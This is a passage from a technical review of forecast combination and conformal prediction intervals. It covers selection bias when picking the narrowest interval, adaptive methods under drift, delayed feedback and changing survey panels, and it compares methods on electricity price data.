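Gasparin and Ramdas also show that the majority vote is never wider than the widest interval, although it can be wider than the average one. Given three nested intervals with widths 10, 8 and 3, it selects the one with width 8, while picking an interval at random would give an average width of 7 and keep the full 1 − α coverage. If the intervals all have the same width, their number is odd and they all overlap, the majority vote is the interval around the median forecast. But a conformal interval built from the median forecast's own past errors is usually narrower and guarantees the full 1 − α coverage. The vote is most useful to someone who receives only the intervals. To be sure of 95 per cent coverage, that user needs intervals issued at 97.5 per cent.

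### What it costs to pick the narrowest interval

Choosing the narrowest of ten 90 per cent intervals can reduce coverage to zero. The chosen interval can miss only if at least one of the ten does, so the argument for the intersection applies, but it limits the miss probability to 10 × 0.1 = 1, which guarantees nothing. Suppose that nine times out of ten, each of ten sources issues an interval wide enough to contain the outcome, and the tenth time it issues a tiny interval of impossible values. If the sources take turns issuing the tiny interval, each has 90 per cent coverage, but the narrowest interval always misses.

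Choosing the narrowest interval loses less coverage when the intervals are valid conformal ones. The narrowest still tends to come from a forecaster whose past errors happened to be small, and that luck does not carry over to the next error. The second column of the table gives the average coverage when the user picks the smallest conformal half-width among ten equally accurate forecasters with independent errors. Correlated errors would reduce the loss, because the ten widths would be more alike.

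| Past errors | Coverage of the narrowest of ten 90% intervals | Yang and Kuchibhotla's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 78% | 59% |
| 99 | 85% | 75% |
| 364 | 88% | 82% |

The last column comes from Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*. They proved that, for independent and identically distributed occasions, picking the narrowest of K conformal intervals leaves coverage of at least

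(1 + 1/n)(1 − α) − (√(½ ln(2K)) + ⅓) / √n.

This holds because, with a long record, the observed share of errors below each threshold is close to the true share for all thresholds at once, and the chance that it is far off for at least one of K forecasters rises only slowly with K. The bound depends on K through its logarithm, so with 99 past errors, going from ten forecasters to a thousand lowers it only from 75 to 68 per cent, and the length of the record has a much larger effect.

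### Restoring the guarantee after a choice

The safest fix is to calibrate on fresh data by splitting the record, as for fitted weights. The user picks the forecaster on one part, discards the half-width computed there, and computes a new one from the other part. This restores the full 1 − α coverage but leaves fewer past errors for each step.

Another option is to keep the whole record and aim for a higher coverage, so that the lower bound on coverage equals the target. Because the bound is loose, this can make the intervals much wider than necessary. With ten candidates and a target of 90 per cent, the interval is unbounded until the record has more than about 240 errors.

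*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) avoids both drawbacks by including the new occasion in the selection, as full conformal prediction includes it in the fitting. For intervals based on absolute errors, the method has four steps, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.

1. For each forecaster, find the k-th smallest and the (k − 1)-th smallest of the n past absolute errors.
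2. Let q be the lowest k-th smallest error among all the forecasters.
3. Keep every forecaster whose (k − 1)-th smallest error is at most q.
4. The prediction set contains every value within q of at least one kept forecaster's new forecast.

Step 3 allows for the possibility that the new error is small. A small new error would lower a forecaster's k-th smallest error to its current (k − 1)-th smallest, and that forecaster might then have been selected. If the occasions are exchangeable, the set has coverage of at least 1 − α for any number of candidates.

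Suppose three forecasters each have 19 past errors, and the user wants 90 per cent coverage, so k is 18.

| Forecaster | New forecast | 17th smallest error | 18th smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 53 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 47 | 8 | 9 |

Here q is 6, and forecasters 1 and 2 are kept. Their intervals are [44, 56] and [47, 59], so the combined interval is [44, 59], compared with [44, 56] for the uncorrected choice. The correction adds no width when the leading forecasters agree, and the added width grows with the distance between their forecasts. If the forecasts are very far apart, the result can be two separate intervals.

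Liang and colleagues tested the repairs on a protein data set, using 400 candidate settings of a quantile-regression method, 500 calibration cases and a coverage target of 90 per cent.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest interval, uncorrected | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Fresh calibration data | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Higher target from the Yang–Kuchibhotla bound | 99.2% | 19.76 |
| New occasion included in the selection | 89.9% | 14.18 |

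The last method's mean width was within about 1 per cent of the best single candidate's, which was 14.01. The uncorrected choice lost only two percentage points of coverage, probably because the candidates were variants of one method and behaved alike. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, with more varied candidates and 100 calibration cases, it lost far more, and the higher target gave unbounded intervals even with two candidates. All these tests used randomly drawn cases. It is not yet known whether the method can be adapted to data that are not exchangeable, such as most forecast records.

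In *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) use stability to correct for the coverage lost through selection. The less a selection rule's choice depends on the particular data, the less that choice can reduce coverage.

Searching over weights multiplies the number of candidates. CALQA, the method of Liu and colleagues, mainly reduces the computation this search takes, in their tests with 10,000 weightings for each group of data. It relies on the fact that moving a share δ of the weight from one forecaster to another shifts the combined forecast by at most δ times the range of the forecasts. If the user divides each miss by a scale at least as large as that range, similar weightings must have similar scores. The same holds for point forecasts. CALQA therefore stores histograms of scores only for a grid of weightings. For any other weighting, it takes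 the conformal correction at a grid point, adds an allowance for the distance, and uses the smallest such sum, which is never below the exact correction. It ranks all the candidates this way and recomputes the exact correction for the best 100.

On five public data sets this ran between 1.3 and 59 times faster than an exact search, with practically the same interval scores on new data. It does not solve the selection problem, however. The chosen weights with their exact corrections still have no coverage guarantee, and they covered too few new cases. With the larger, stored correction, a guarantee does hold for independent and identically distributed days, but the guaranteed coverage is below the target by an allowance of the order of √(ln G / n), where G is the number of grid points and n the number of calibration days. The allowance does not depend on the number of candidates, here 10,000.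 But in Liu and colleagues' example, one quarter of German electricity prices with 84 grid points and at most 54 days, it is above 0.2, twice the intended miss rate of 0.1. For records of that length they advise checking the chosen weights on days that the search did not use.

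## Intervals that adapt as errors and forecasters change

Conformal intervals keep their guaranteed coverage only while the errors are exchangeable, and few forecast records stay exchangeable for long. The simplest violation is drift, a change in the distribution of the errors. For example, if a forecaster's errors are normal with standard deviation 4, the 90 per cent interval is the forecast plus or minus 6.6. If the standard deviation rises to 5, this interval covers 81 per cent of outcomes. If the standard deviation stays at 4 but the forecaster develops a bias of 4, it covers 74 per cent.

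Serial dependence also breaks exchangeability. If large errors follow large errors, coverage can still be right on average, but the misses come in runs. If errors tend to keep the same sign, a forecast that has just fallen short by 5 will probably fall short again, and an interval that uses the last error like any other doesn't account for this.

### Rolling windows and fading weights

The usual remedy for drift is a rolling window, which keeps only the latest errors. If the standard deviation of the errors suddenly doubles, a 90 per cent interval from a rolling window covers 59 per cent of outcomes at first, 71 per cent when new errors fill a quarter of the window, and 81 per cent when they fill half. Coverage recovers sooner with a short window but varies more by chance.

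Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let old errors fade gradually:

1. Give each past occasion i a weight w(i) between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. A common choice is ρ^j for an occasion j steps ago, with ρ slightly below 1.
2. Give the new occasion the weight 1, and divide all the weights by their total.
3. Let q be the smallest past score for which the scores up to and including q hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. If there is none, the interval is unbounded.

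*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) points out that equal weights give the ordinary conformal interval. With ρ = 0.95, an error from 50 occasions ago has a weight of 0.08. In a long record, the past errors together have a share ρ of the total weight, so a 95 per cent interval is unbounded whenever ρ is below 0.95, however many errors the user has. The quantile is about as noisy as one from 39 equally weighted errors when ρ = 0.95, and as one from 199 when ρ = 0.99.

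Barber and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − Σᵢ w(i) d(i) / (1 + Σᵢ w(i)).

Here d(i) is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the scores and the same distribution with occasion i and the new occasion swapped. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the errors are exchangeable, every d(i) is zero and the weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage. The bound needs no assumption about how the errors depend on each other, and it involves only the errors, not the forecasters' inputs.

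For independent errors, d(i) is at most twice the distance between the error distributions on the two occasions. If the distribution moves by at most 0.001 per occasion, equal weights on 200 past errors could lose up to 20 percentage points of coverage, while weights with ρ = 0.95 on a long record could lose up to 3.8.

These are worst cases. For normal errors with constant spread, a movement of 0.001 per occasion corresponds to a bias that grows by a quarter of a standard deviation every hundred occasions. If the forecaster started unbiased, even an interval built only from errors 200 occasions old would cover 86 per cent.

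In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90 per cent target for a long stretch, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to it. The theorem requires fixed weights, so its guarantee no longer holds if a user tries several values of ρ and keeps the one that gives the narrowest intervals.

### Feedback from misses

The distances d(i) are unknown, but the user does learn whether each interval contained the outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this as feedback:

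1. Start with a working miss rate a(1) equal to the target α.
2. On occasion t, build the usual conformal interval with a(t) in place of α. If a(t) is below 0, the interval is unbounded, and if it is above 1, the interval is empty.
3. Once the outcome is known, let miss(t) be 1 if it fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and set

a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (α − miss(t)).

The constant g is the step size. With α = 0.1 and g = 0.05, a hit raises the working rate by 0.005, which narrows later intervals, and a miss lowers it by 0.045, so nine hits offset one miss. Three misses in a row lower the rate from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next seven intervals are unbounded.

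Adding up the updates over T occasions gives a(T+1) = a(1) + g × (αT − number of misses). Rearranged, this is

share of misses − α = (a(1) − a(T+1)) / (gT).

The working rate cannot wander far. Once it is below 0, the interval contains every possible outcome, so the next update raises it. Once it is above 1, the interval is empty and the next update lowers it. It therefore stays between −g and 1 + g, and the share of misses differs from α by at most

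(max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (gT).

For g = 0.05, 500 outcomes and a starting rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.95/25 = 0.038, so coverage lies between 86.2 and 93.8 per cent. The exact step sizes give a tighter result. They keep the rate between −0.045 and 1.005, so the number of misses must be between 32 and 52 out of 500.

The derivation uses only arithmetic, not probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent. It also holds if the forecasters change their methods or the panel changes.

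But the bound guarantees very little about any single interval. Someone who ignores the forecasts and issues nine unbounded intervals followed by an empty one has exactly 90 per cent coverage. The adaptive rule does much the same if the step is too large. With g = 10, a hit raises the working rate by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. If the first interval, at a rate of 0.1, contains the outcome, the rate rises to 1.1 and the next interval is empty. That miss lowers the rate to −7.9, and eight unbounded intervals follow before the rate returns to 0.1. The bound for 500 outcomes is 0.002, far tighter than before, although nine intervals in ten are useless.

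Gibbs and Candès used g = 0.005. Over 500 outcomes, that step guarantees only about 86 per cent coverage, but the interval widths are much steadier. They predicted the daily squared returns of individual shares with a volatility model refitted on 1,250 trading days, and scored each forecast by its absolute error divided by the forecast. With the adaptive rule, coverage over moving 500-day stretches stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss. With a fixed miss rate, coverage at times moved well away from 90 per cent, as it did for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They plotted four shares chosen because the fixed rate clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive rule also performed well on the other eight they examined.

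### Moving the width directly

The same feedback can act on the half-width q of the interval:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η × (miss(t) − α).

With η = 1 and a half-width of 9, a hit at the 90 per cent level reduces the half-width to 8.9 and a miss increases it to 9.9. Each update is also a small gradient-descent step on the pinball loss for the 1 − α quantile of the absolute error. The intervals are always finite, but the long-run guarantee now requires bounded errors.

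Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) extended the rule into conformal PID control. The name comes from engineering, where a proportional-integral-derivative controller, such as a thermostat, responds to the current deviation from a target, the accumulated deviation and the expected change. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, write it as

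q(t+1) = p(t+1) + K × tan(I(t) × ln t / (t × C)) + ŝ(t+1),

with negative values set to zero.

The first term, p, follows the rule above, with a step proportional to the range of recent absolute errors. In the second term, I(t) is the excess of misses, meaning the number so far minus αt, and K and C are constants. The tangent makes this term grow faster than the excess. With C = 0.5, five excess misses after 100 outcomes add 0.50K to the half-width, and ten add 1.32K. The last term is a forecast of the next absolute error from past ones, so the interval can widen before a miss occurs, for instance on Mondays if errors are always larger then.

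### Weighting several adaptive rules

All these rules have constants that the user must choose. Another approach is to run M versions side by side and weight them by their record. The same algorithm works for quantile forecasts from any source:

1. Give all versions equal weight.
2. On each occasion, issue the weighted average of their quantile forecasts.
3. After the outcome, multiply each version's weight by exp(−ξ × its pinball loss), where ξ is a learning rate, and rescale the weights to add up to one.

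The regret is the total loss of the weighted average minus that of the best single version in hindsight. If no single loss exceeds B, the regret after T occasions is at most

ln(M)/ξ + ξTB²/8,

for any sequence of outcomes. The best choice of ξ gives B × √(T ln(M)/2), which is 24B for ten versions and 500 outcomes, or 0.048B per outcome. The bound grows slowly with the number of versions, but B is the loss from the worst miss that could occur. If that is twenty times the best version's typical loss, the bound allows an average loss almost twice as large as the best version's.

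A version that performs badly for a long time can lose so much weight that it takes equally long to recover. A fixed-share step prevents this by redistributing a small fraction of the total weight equally among all versions after each update.

Gibbs and Candès apply this kind of weighting to versions of their own rule with different step sizes. They describe the method, known as DtACI, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). AgACI, a 2022 method by Zaffran and colleagues, weights the interval ends instead.

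Low regret does not guarantee coverage. If all versions are too narrow, their weighted average is too narrow as well. Even if each version has the right coverage, the average may not, because it can miss on different occasions than the versions do.

PID-Expert, the method of Liu, Kang and colleagues, addresses this with a second layer of feedback. It runs 343 PID controllers with different constants on the same point forecasts, and each keeps its own record of misses. Controller m's loss on occasion t is

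(its interval width / a typical width) + λ(t) × (1 if it missed, 0 if not).

After each interval the user issues, the penalty λ rises by 0.018 if that interval missed or falls by 0.002 if it hit, but never below zero. When the issued intervals miss too often, weight moves to controllers that miss less. The issued half-width is the weighted average of the 343 controllers' half-widths, after a fixed-share step.

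The guarantee is weaker than the plain adaptive rule's, because the weights can't make the interval wider than the widest controller's. The average miss rate is at most α + λ(T)/(0.02T), and this bound approaches α only if λ grows more slowly than T. To show that it does, Liu, Kang and colleagues have to assume that the probability of a miss falls below α once λ is high enough.

The table gives their results for one-step-ahead 90 per cent intervals. In the simulations, the forecast is always 0 while the true mean stays at 0, drifts or jumps, to mimic a forecaster whose bias changes. The real data are hourly bike-share trips in Washington and 15-minute electricity demand from industrial firms in Ordos, China. For both, the forecast is the plain mean of six statistical forecasts. Each cell shows the mean width and then the interval score divided by the mean absolute error of a naive forecast.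 Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of 90 per cent in every cell.

| Data | DtACI | Conformal PID | PID-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, constant mean | 3.30; 3.66 | 3.41; 3.79 | 3.34; 3.71 |
| Simulation, drifting mean | 5.80; 5.94 | 5.08; 5.37 | 4.98; 5.27 |
| Simulation, jumping mean | 4.53; 4.80 | 4.26; 4.60 | 4.17; 4.51 |
| Bike trips (rides per hour) | 446; 3.56 | 478; 3.65 | 446; 3.57 |
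| Electricity demand (thousand kWh) | 84.4; 3.26 | 86.9; 3.33 | 84.0; 3.25 |

PID-Expert's intervals were 2 to 7 per cent narrower than conformal PID's throughout. PID-Expert was clearly better than DtACI only in the simulations with a changing mean. With a constant mean, the ideal 90 per cent interval is 3.29 wide. The ability to adapt made PID-Expert's intervals 1.5 per cent wider than that and DtACI's almost no wider. Using only the controller with the highest weight gave narrower intervals, but on the bike data they covered just 89 per cent of outcomes.

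The choice of point forecast mattered more than the choice between these methods. On the bike data, PID-Expert scored 2.84 when it used only the forecast from a small neural network, one of the six forecasts, and 3.57 when it used the mean of all six.

### Whole distributions

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts one interval at a time, whereas *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) corrects a whole combined distribution, based on where recent outcomes fell within it. If 8 per cent of recent outcomes fell below its 5 per cent quantile, for example, the corrected distribution gives the region below that quantile a probability closer to 8 per cent. The correction is a curve like the beta-transformed pool's, but its parameters change after every outcome, in the direction that would have improved the latest forecast.

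The corrected distributions were better calibrated on exchange rates for nine major currencies and on American inflation, but their scores improved mainly where the original distributions were badly calibrated. Wu and Griffin explain this by showing that the largest possible gain in expected logarithmic score equals the original miscalibration, measured as a divergence between distributions. A nearly calibrated forecast therefore has little to gain and can get worse if the correction curve is wrong.

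A distribution can also have a guarantee for arbitrary sequences of outcomes. Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. For outcomes in a bounded range, they prove that a forecaster can always make the average miscalibration shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of outcomes. For the nine deciles and 500 outcomes, their bound limits the root mean square gap between stated and observed frequencies to 2.5 percentage points, apart from a slight smoothing of the frequencies. In the long run, the strategy can also score as well as the best of several given forecasters. The exact strategy is hard to compute in some cases, so their practical algorithm takes gradient steps and has a weaker guarantee.

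### Outcomes that arrive late

A forecast issued today for h periods ahead cannot produce feedback until the outcome arrives, by which time the user has issued h − 1 more forecasts. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, apply each update when the outcome arrives:

q(t+h) = q(t+h−1) + η × (miss(t) − α).

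Their q is an amount added to both ends of a weather model's own interval, but it can equally be the half-width around a combined forecast. Adding up the updates gives

share of misses − α = (q(T+h) − q(h)) / (ηT).

Delayed outcomes loosen the bound on excess misses. Suppose q is the interval's half-width and no absolute error exceeds some limit. Once q passes that limit, new intervals can't miss, but the intervals for the h − 1 forecasts still awaiting outcomes can, and each may raise q by up to η(1 − α). Allowing for the delay therefore adds a term h(1 − α)/T to the bound. For forecasts five days ahead and 500 outcomes, this term is 0.9 percentage points. For monthly forecasts twelve months ahead over ten years, it is 9 points, almost as large as the target miss rate.

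When feedback is late, misses also tend to come in runs. If all twelve monthly forecasts issued in the year before a recession miss, the adaptive rule with g = 0.05 lowers the working rate from 0.1 to −0.44. The intervals are then unbounded for more than seven years, because it takes 88 monthly hits to bring the rate back to zero. With g = 0.005, the same run lowers the rate only to 0.046, and the intervals widen to about the 95 per cent level.

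Asch and colleagues tested their method on global temperature and rainfall forecasts from 2022 to 2024 by three AI weather models, which produce 25 to 56 runs per forecast. They kept a separate correction for each lead time, variable and location. The models' own intervals were usually too narrow. After correction, coverage was almost exactly as stated at lead times from 1 to 15 days, and the CRPS hardly changed. Ensemble model output statistics also improved calibration, but less. On days when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for that place and date, the raw intervals were worse everywhere. The correction helped on average, but coverage remained too low, especially for heavy rain. The method's guarantee doesn't apply to days selected by their outcome.

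Some adaptive methods for longer horizons require access to the forecasting models. EnbPI (Xu and Xie, 2021) trains many copies of a model on random resamples of the data. For each past occasion, it computes an error from the copies that did not train on it, and it keeps a sliding window of these errors. *A general framework for multi-step ahead adaptive conformal heteroscedastic time series forecasting* (Sousa, Tomé and Moreira, 2022) combines this with quantile regression, an adaptive working miss rate, and a model that forecasts all horizons at once. Someone who only receives forecasts can't retrain the models, but can use the sliding window and the adaptive rate. The resampling step mainly provides a substitute for genuine forecast errors, which this user already has.

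### When the panel changes

All these rules treat the combined forecast as if it came from one forecaster, but in a survey the group behind it changes. If four members forecast 48, 50, 52 and 54, their mean is 51. Without the member at 54, the mean drops to 50 although nobody has changed their view.

The number of respondents has a fairly small effect on the interval's width, because they share most of their error. In Example A the mean of four forecasts has an error standard deviation of 3.16, and the mean of two has 3.46, so losing half the panel should widen the interval by about 10 per cent. Losing members who usually forecast higher or lower than the others can have a larger effect, because it shifts the mean. Subtracting each forecaster's average past error before averaging is a simple way to prevent this shift. Newcomers have no past errors, so the user can start with the panel's average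 past error for them.

Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, go further and infer the forecasts that absent members would have given. Suppose two forecasters have equal weight in the combination and usually forecast inflation of 2.0 and 2.4 per cent. When the first forecasts one point more than usual, the second typically forecasts 0.9 points more. If the first forecasts 3.0 per cent this quarter and the second gives no forecast, the second would be expected to have forecast 3.3 per cent, which makes the combined forecast 3.15 per cent.

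- Dropping the absent forecaster gives 3.0.
- Carrying forward an earlier answer of 2.4 gives 2.7.
- Inferring the missing forecast gives 2.4 + 0.9 × (3.0 − 2.0) = 3.3, and the combination is 3.15.

Inferring the missing answer is equivalent to raising the first forecaster's weight from 0.5 to 0.95 and adding a constant of 0.3. The uncertainty about that answer adds to the variance of the combined forecast. When a forecaster joins, the rule works in reverse, so the combined forecast is the same as it would have been without the new member until that member's answer arrives. In the paper's printed formula for absences, the constant uses the current forecasts (3.0 here) instead of the usual ones (2.0), which would exactly cancel the extra weight.

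The data are forecasts of euro-area inflation one year ahead from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. More than 130 forecasters have taken part since the survey began, many with long gaps. Those who answered more often also tended to have smaller errors, so absences are not random. Johnson and colleagues used the 16 who answered most often over 99 quarters, taking the first 42 quarters for starting values and the other 57 for testing. Forecasters in this survey give full distributions, so a user with only point forecasts would first have to build a distribution for each forecaster from past errors.

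Compared with the plain average of whoever answered, their method reduced the root mean square error by 7 to 8 per cent. Carrying forward old answers raised it by 3 per cent, and replacing missing answers with the forecaster's own average raised it by 5 per cent. The method also improved the total logarithmic score by 32 to 33 over the 57 quarters, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 1.8 times as much probability density as the plain average did. Most of this improvement came during the inflation surge after the pandemic, and for a time in the middle of the sample the method did worse than the average.

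The inference about absent members accounts for little of the gain in score. The method also estimates weights, an intercept and a variance that change over time, and the plain average has none of these. When Johnson and colleagues set the assumed correlation between forecasters to zero, so that an absent member's weight went to nobody else, the score gain was still 30 to 31, but the point forecasts had an error 13 to 16 per cent larger than the plain average's. With 20 forecasters instead of 16, the improvement in point accuracy shrank to between 1 and 4 per cent in eight of nine versions.

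A forecaster may also change method without telling anyone, for example when a supplier replaces its model. Such a change shows up slowly in the errors. With an error standard deviation of 4, a new bias of 4 takes ten outcomes to reach about three standard errors. Comparing the forecasters' forecasts with each other is faster, because the common error cancels. If two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their forecasts has a standard deviation of 2.5, and the same bias is as clear after four forecasts, before any outcome has arrived. This assumes that the differences are independent from one occasion to the next. The comparison also can't detect a change that all forecasters make together, or one that affects only the size of the common error.

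### Adding back part of the last error

When the combination's errors are correlated over time, the user can shift the interval as well as change its width. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, add half of the last combined error to the next combined forecast. Their first example uses two forecasts of monthly airline traffic in 1953, taken from Bates and Granger (1969). The forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188. Averaging them reduced this to 150, and adding back half of the previous month's error reduced it to 103.

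If successive errors have correlation r, the correction multiplies the mean squared error by 1.25 − r, so it helps when r is above 0.25. The airline errors had a correlation of about 0.54, which gives a predicted factor of 0.71, close to the actual 0.69.

Liu and Vasnev then applied the correction to the mean one-quarter-ahead forecast from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1969 to 2025 (from 1981 for consumer prices). The table shows the root mean square error of the corrected forecast relative to that of the uncorrected mean. In the first two columns, the correction uses last quarter's actual error. In the third, it uses the forecasters' own estimate of the current quarter in place of the outcome.

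| Variable | Actual last error, all years | Actual last error, without 2020–2022 | Estimated last error, without 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Output growth | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Consumer prices | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The pandemic reverses the result for unemployment, because the correction carried an enormous error into the following quarter. Nobody could have achieved the results in the second column, because the statistics office has not yet published the current quarter's outcome when the survey's members forecast the next one. With the estimate in place of that outcome, the correction still helps only for unemployment. With the latest fully known error, which is a quarter older, the best correction factor reduced the error for unemployment by 1 per cent and gave practically no improvement for the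 other variables. The formula predicts this if the correlation fades geometrically. A correlation of r = 0.53 between neighbouring quarters then falls to 0.28 two quarters apart, barely above the 0.25 at which the correction stops helping.

The correction can also make forecasts worse if the errors become less correlated. In a simulation where the correlation fell sharply halfway through, adding back half the last error raised the mean squared error by 11 per cent after the change. Re-estimating the fraction from the whole record raised the mean squared error by 21 per cent, because the estimate still reflected the earlier period.

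In a daily market where each outcome is known before the next forecast, the timing problem does not arise. The user corrects each past forecast using only the outcomes published by then, and builds the interval from the remaining errors. If the root mean square of these errors is 15 per cent smaller than before the correction and their distribution has the same shape, the interval is 15 per cent narrower at the same coverage.

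## How the methods compare on the same forecasts

Interval scores depend on both the point forecasts and the method that turns them into intervals, so a study must give several methods identical forecasts for the same occasions to isolate the method's effect. Two studies of electricity prices and one of 14,407 monthly series do this, but each of their methods uses forecasts from a single model or from variants of one model. An older study uses a real panel of forecasters, the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, but has only 59 quarters for testing.

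### Seven methods on 25 networks

Lipiecki and Uniejewski tested seven methods on their 25 neural networks' forecasts of the German day-ahead price, using a calibration window of 364 days. The test covered 2020 through 2024, including the pandemic and the price crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The table gives interval scores converted from the paper's pinball losses. The CRPS figures leave out the factor of two, and all scores are in euros per megawatt-hour. The last column gives the time that one thread of an Apple M2 Pro chip needed for one day's forecasts.

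| Method | Interval score, 98% | Interval score, 80% | CRPS 2020 | CRPS 2021 | CRPS 2022 | CRPS 2023 | CRPS 2024 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error quantiles | 200.4 | 88.5 | 1.54 | 4.54 | 11.27 | 5.73 | 7.76 | 1 ms |
| Conformal, absolute errors | 199.0 | 89.0 | 1.55 | 4.53 | 11.31 | 5.70 | 7.77 | 1 ms |
| Isotonic distributional regression | 236.0 | 83.5 | 1.58 | 4.68 | 11.43 | 5.02 | 7.78 | 0.1 s |
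| QRA | 217.6 | 84.5 | 1.63 | 4.71 | 11.76 | 5.40 | 7.78 | 30 s |
| QRM (regression on the mean forecast) | 171.0 | 81.1 | 1.55 | 4.34 | 11.01 | 5.27 | 7.61 | 10 s |
| QRA with lasso | 157.6 | 77.1 | 1.52 | 4.22 | 11.00 | 5.10 | 7.49 | 600 s |
| iQRA (non-negative weights) | 156.2 | 77.3 | 1.52 | 4.23 | 11.01 | 5.13 | 7.48 | 20 s |

The lasso and iQRA performed almost equally well. Their interval scores did not differ significantly in a test of predictive ability, and iQRA was significantly better than the other five methods at every level.

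The methods differ much more in the interval score of their 98 per cent intervals than in the CRPS. Conformal prediction's interval score is 27 per cent higher than iQRA's, but its CRPS over the five years is only 5 per cent higher. The CRPS is much less sensitive to a wrong width. If the errors are normal and the issued distribution is 20 per cent too narrow, the expected CRPS rises by about 1 per cent, the 80 per cent interval score by 4 per cent and the 98 per cent interval score by 16 per cent. A user who cares about rare outcomes should therefore not choose a method by its CRPS alone.

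Lipiecki and Uniejewski plot the coverage errors instead of tabulating them. QRM, the lasso and iQRA had small coverage errors and little tail bias at all four levels from 80 to 98 per cent, with iQRA slightly ahead. QRA's misses fell fairly evenly on both sides of the interval, but its coverage was further from the stated level. Isotonic distributional regression did badly on both coverage and tail bias.

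Error quantiles and conformal prediction had good coverage, especially at 96 and 98 per cent, but the outcomes outside their intervals fell more often on one side than the other. Their 98 per cent intervals still scored far worse than iQRA's, because their width does not change with the forecast or with how much the networks disagree.

All the methods are fast enough for daily use, but computing time matters when testing a method on a long record. On one thread, repeating the five years would take about two seconds for conformal prediction, ten hours for iQRA and nearly thirteen days for the lasso with its search for the best penalty.

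### An average of three methods

A year earlier, Lipiecki and colleagues had made a similar comparison on German and Spanish prices from 27 June 2019 to the end of 2023. They produced the point forecasts by training one regression model with about 250 inputs on histories of 56, 84, 1,092 and 1,456 days. They fitted each post-processing method on the latest 28, 56, 91 and 182 days and averaged the four resulting distributions.

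In the table, "normal errors" means a normal distribution around the mean forecast. The average in the fifth row is the mean of the probabilities from QRM, conformal prediction and isotonic regression. The neural network in the last row outputs the four parameters of a distribution that can be skewed and heavy-tailed, without using the point forecasts. The scores are CRPS, again without the factor of two.

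| Method | Germany 2019–20 | Germany 2021 | Germany 2022 | Germany 2023 | Spain 2019–20 | Spain 2021 | Spain 2022 | Spain 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 1.41 | 4.37 | 10.88 | 4.64 | 1.02 | 4.17 | 7.41 | 4.74 |
| QRM | 1.35 | 4.19 | 10.65 | 4.42 | 0.98 | 4.03 | 7.14 | 4.72 |
| Conformal | 1.37 | 4.40 | 10.86 | 4.58 | 1.01 | 4.21 | 7.37 | 4.70 |
| Isotonic | 1.42 | 4.39 | 10.93 | 4.34 | 0.99 | 4.18 | 7.27 | 4.36 |
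| Average of the three | 1.31 | 3.97 | 10.20 | 4.22 | 0.94 | 3.83 | 6.98 | 4.37 |
| Neural network | 1.34 | 5.40 | 13.38 | 5.27 | 0.99 | 4.63 | 8.30 | 4.38 |

The average had the lowest CRPS in every column except Spain in 2023, where isotonic regression alone was marginally better. Over the whole period its CRPS was about 4 per cent below QRM's in both countries. All three methods started from the same four forecasts, so the average gained because the methods make different mistakes, not because it had extra information about the price.

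Lipiecki and colleagues measured each method's share of the gain with Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Isotonic regression contributed most in both countries, although QRM was steadier on its own. Conformal prediction contributed least. All three methods together did better than any pair.

Averaging the four point forecasts first worked best for quantile regression and conformal prediction, but isotonic regression did significantly better when it built a distribution from each forecast and the distributions were then averaged.

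The neural network was competitive in 2019 and 2020 but failed in 2021 and 2022. Its settings came from a search on data for 2015 to 2018, and Lipiecki and colleagues kept them throughout because a new search takes two to three weeks. More frequent searches might have kept the network competitive. Even without the search, it took over six hours to produce forecasts for the test period. On the same server, conformal prediction took 10 to 15 seconds, isotonic regression 15 to 20 seconds and QRM 10 to 15 minutes.

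### Fitted errors and genuine forecast errors

Zaborowski and colleagues tested post-processing on 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, which cover subjects from demography to finance. They used the latest 27 years of each series and forecast the last 12 months, one to twelve months ahead. The forecasts came from three standard statistical models (Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA), each of which also gives a normal distribution using its own variance formula.

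The table shows the percentage by which post-processing reduced the CRPS of that normal distribution, on average over the horizons. "Fitted" means that the method learned from the model's errors on its own training data, and "genuine" means that it learned from real one-month-ahead forecast errors. GARCH is a model in which the error variance depends on the previous error and the previous variance.

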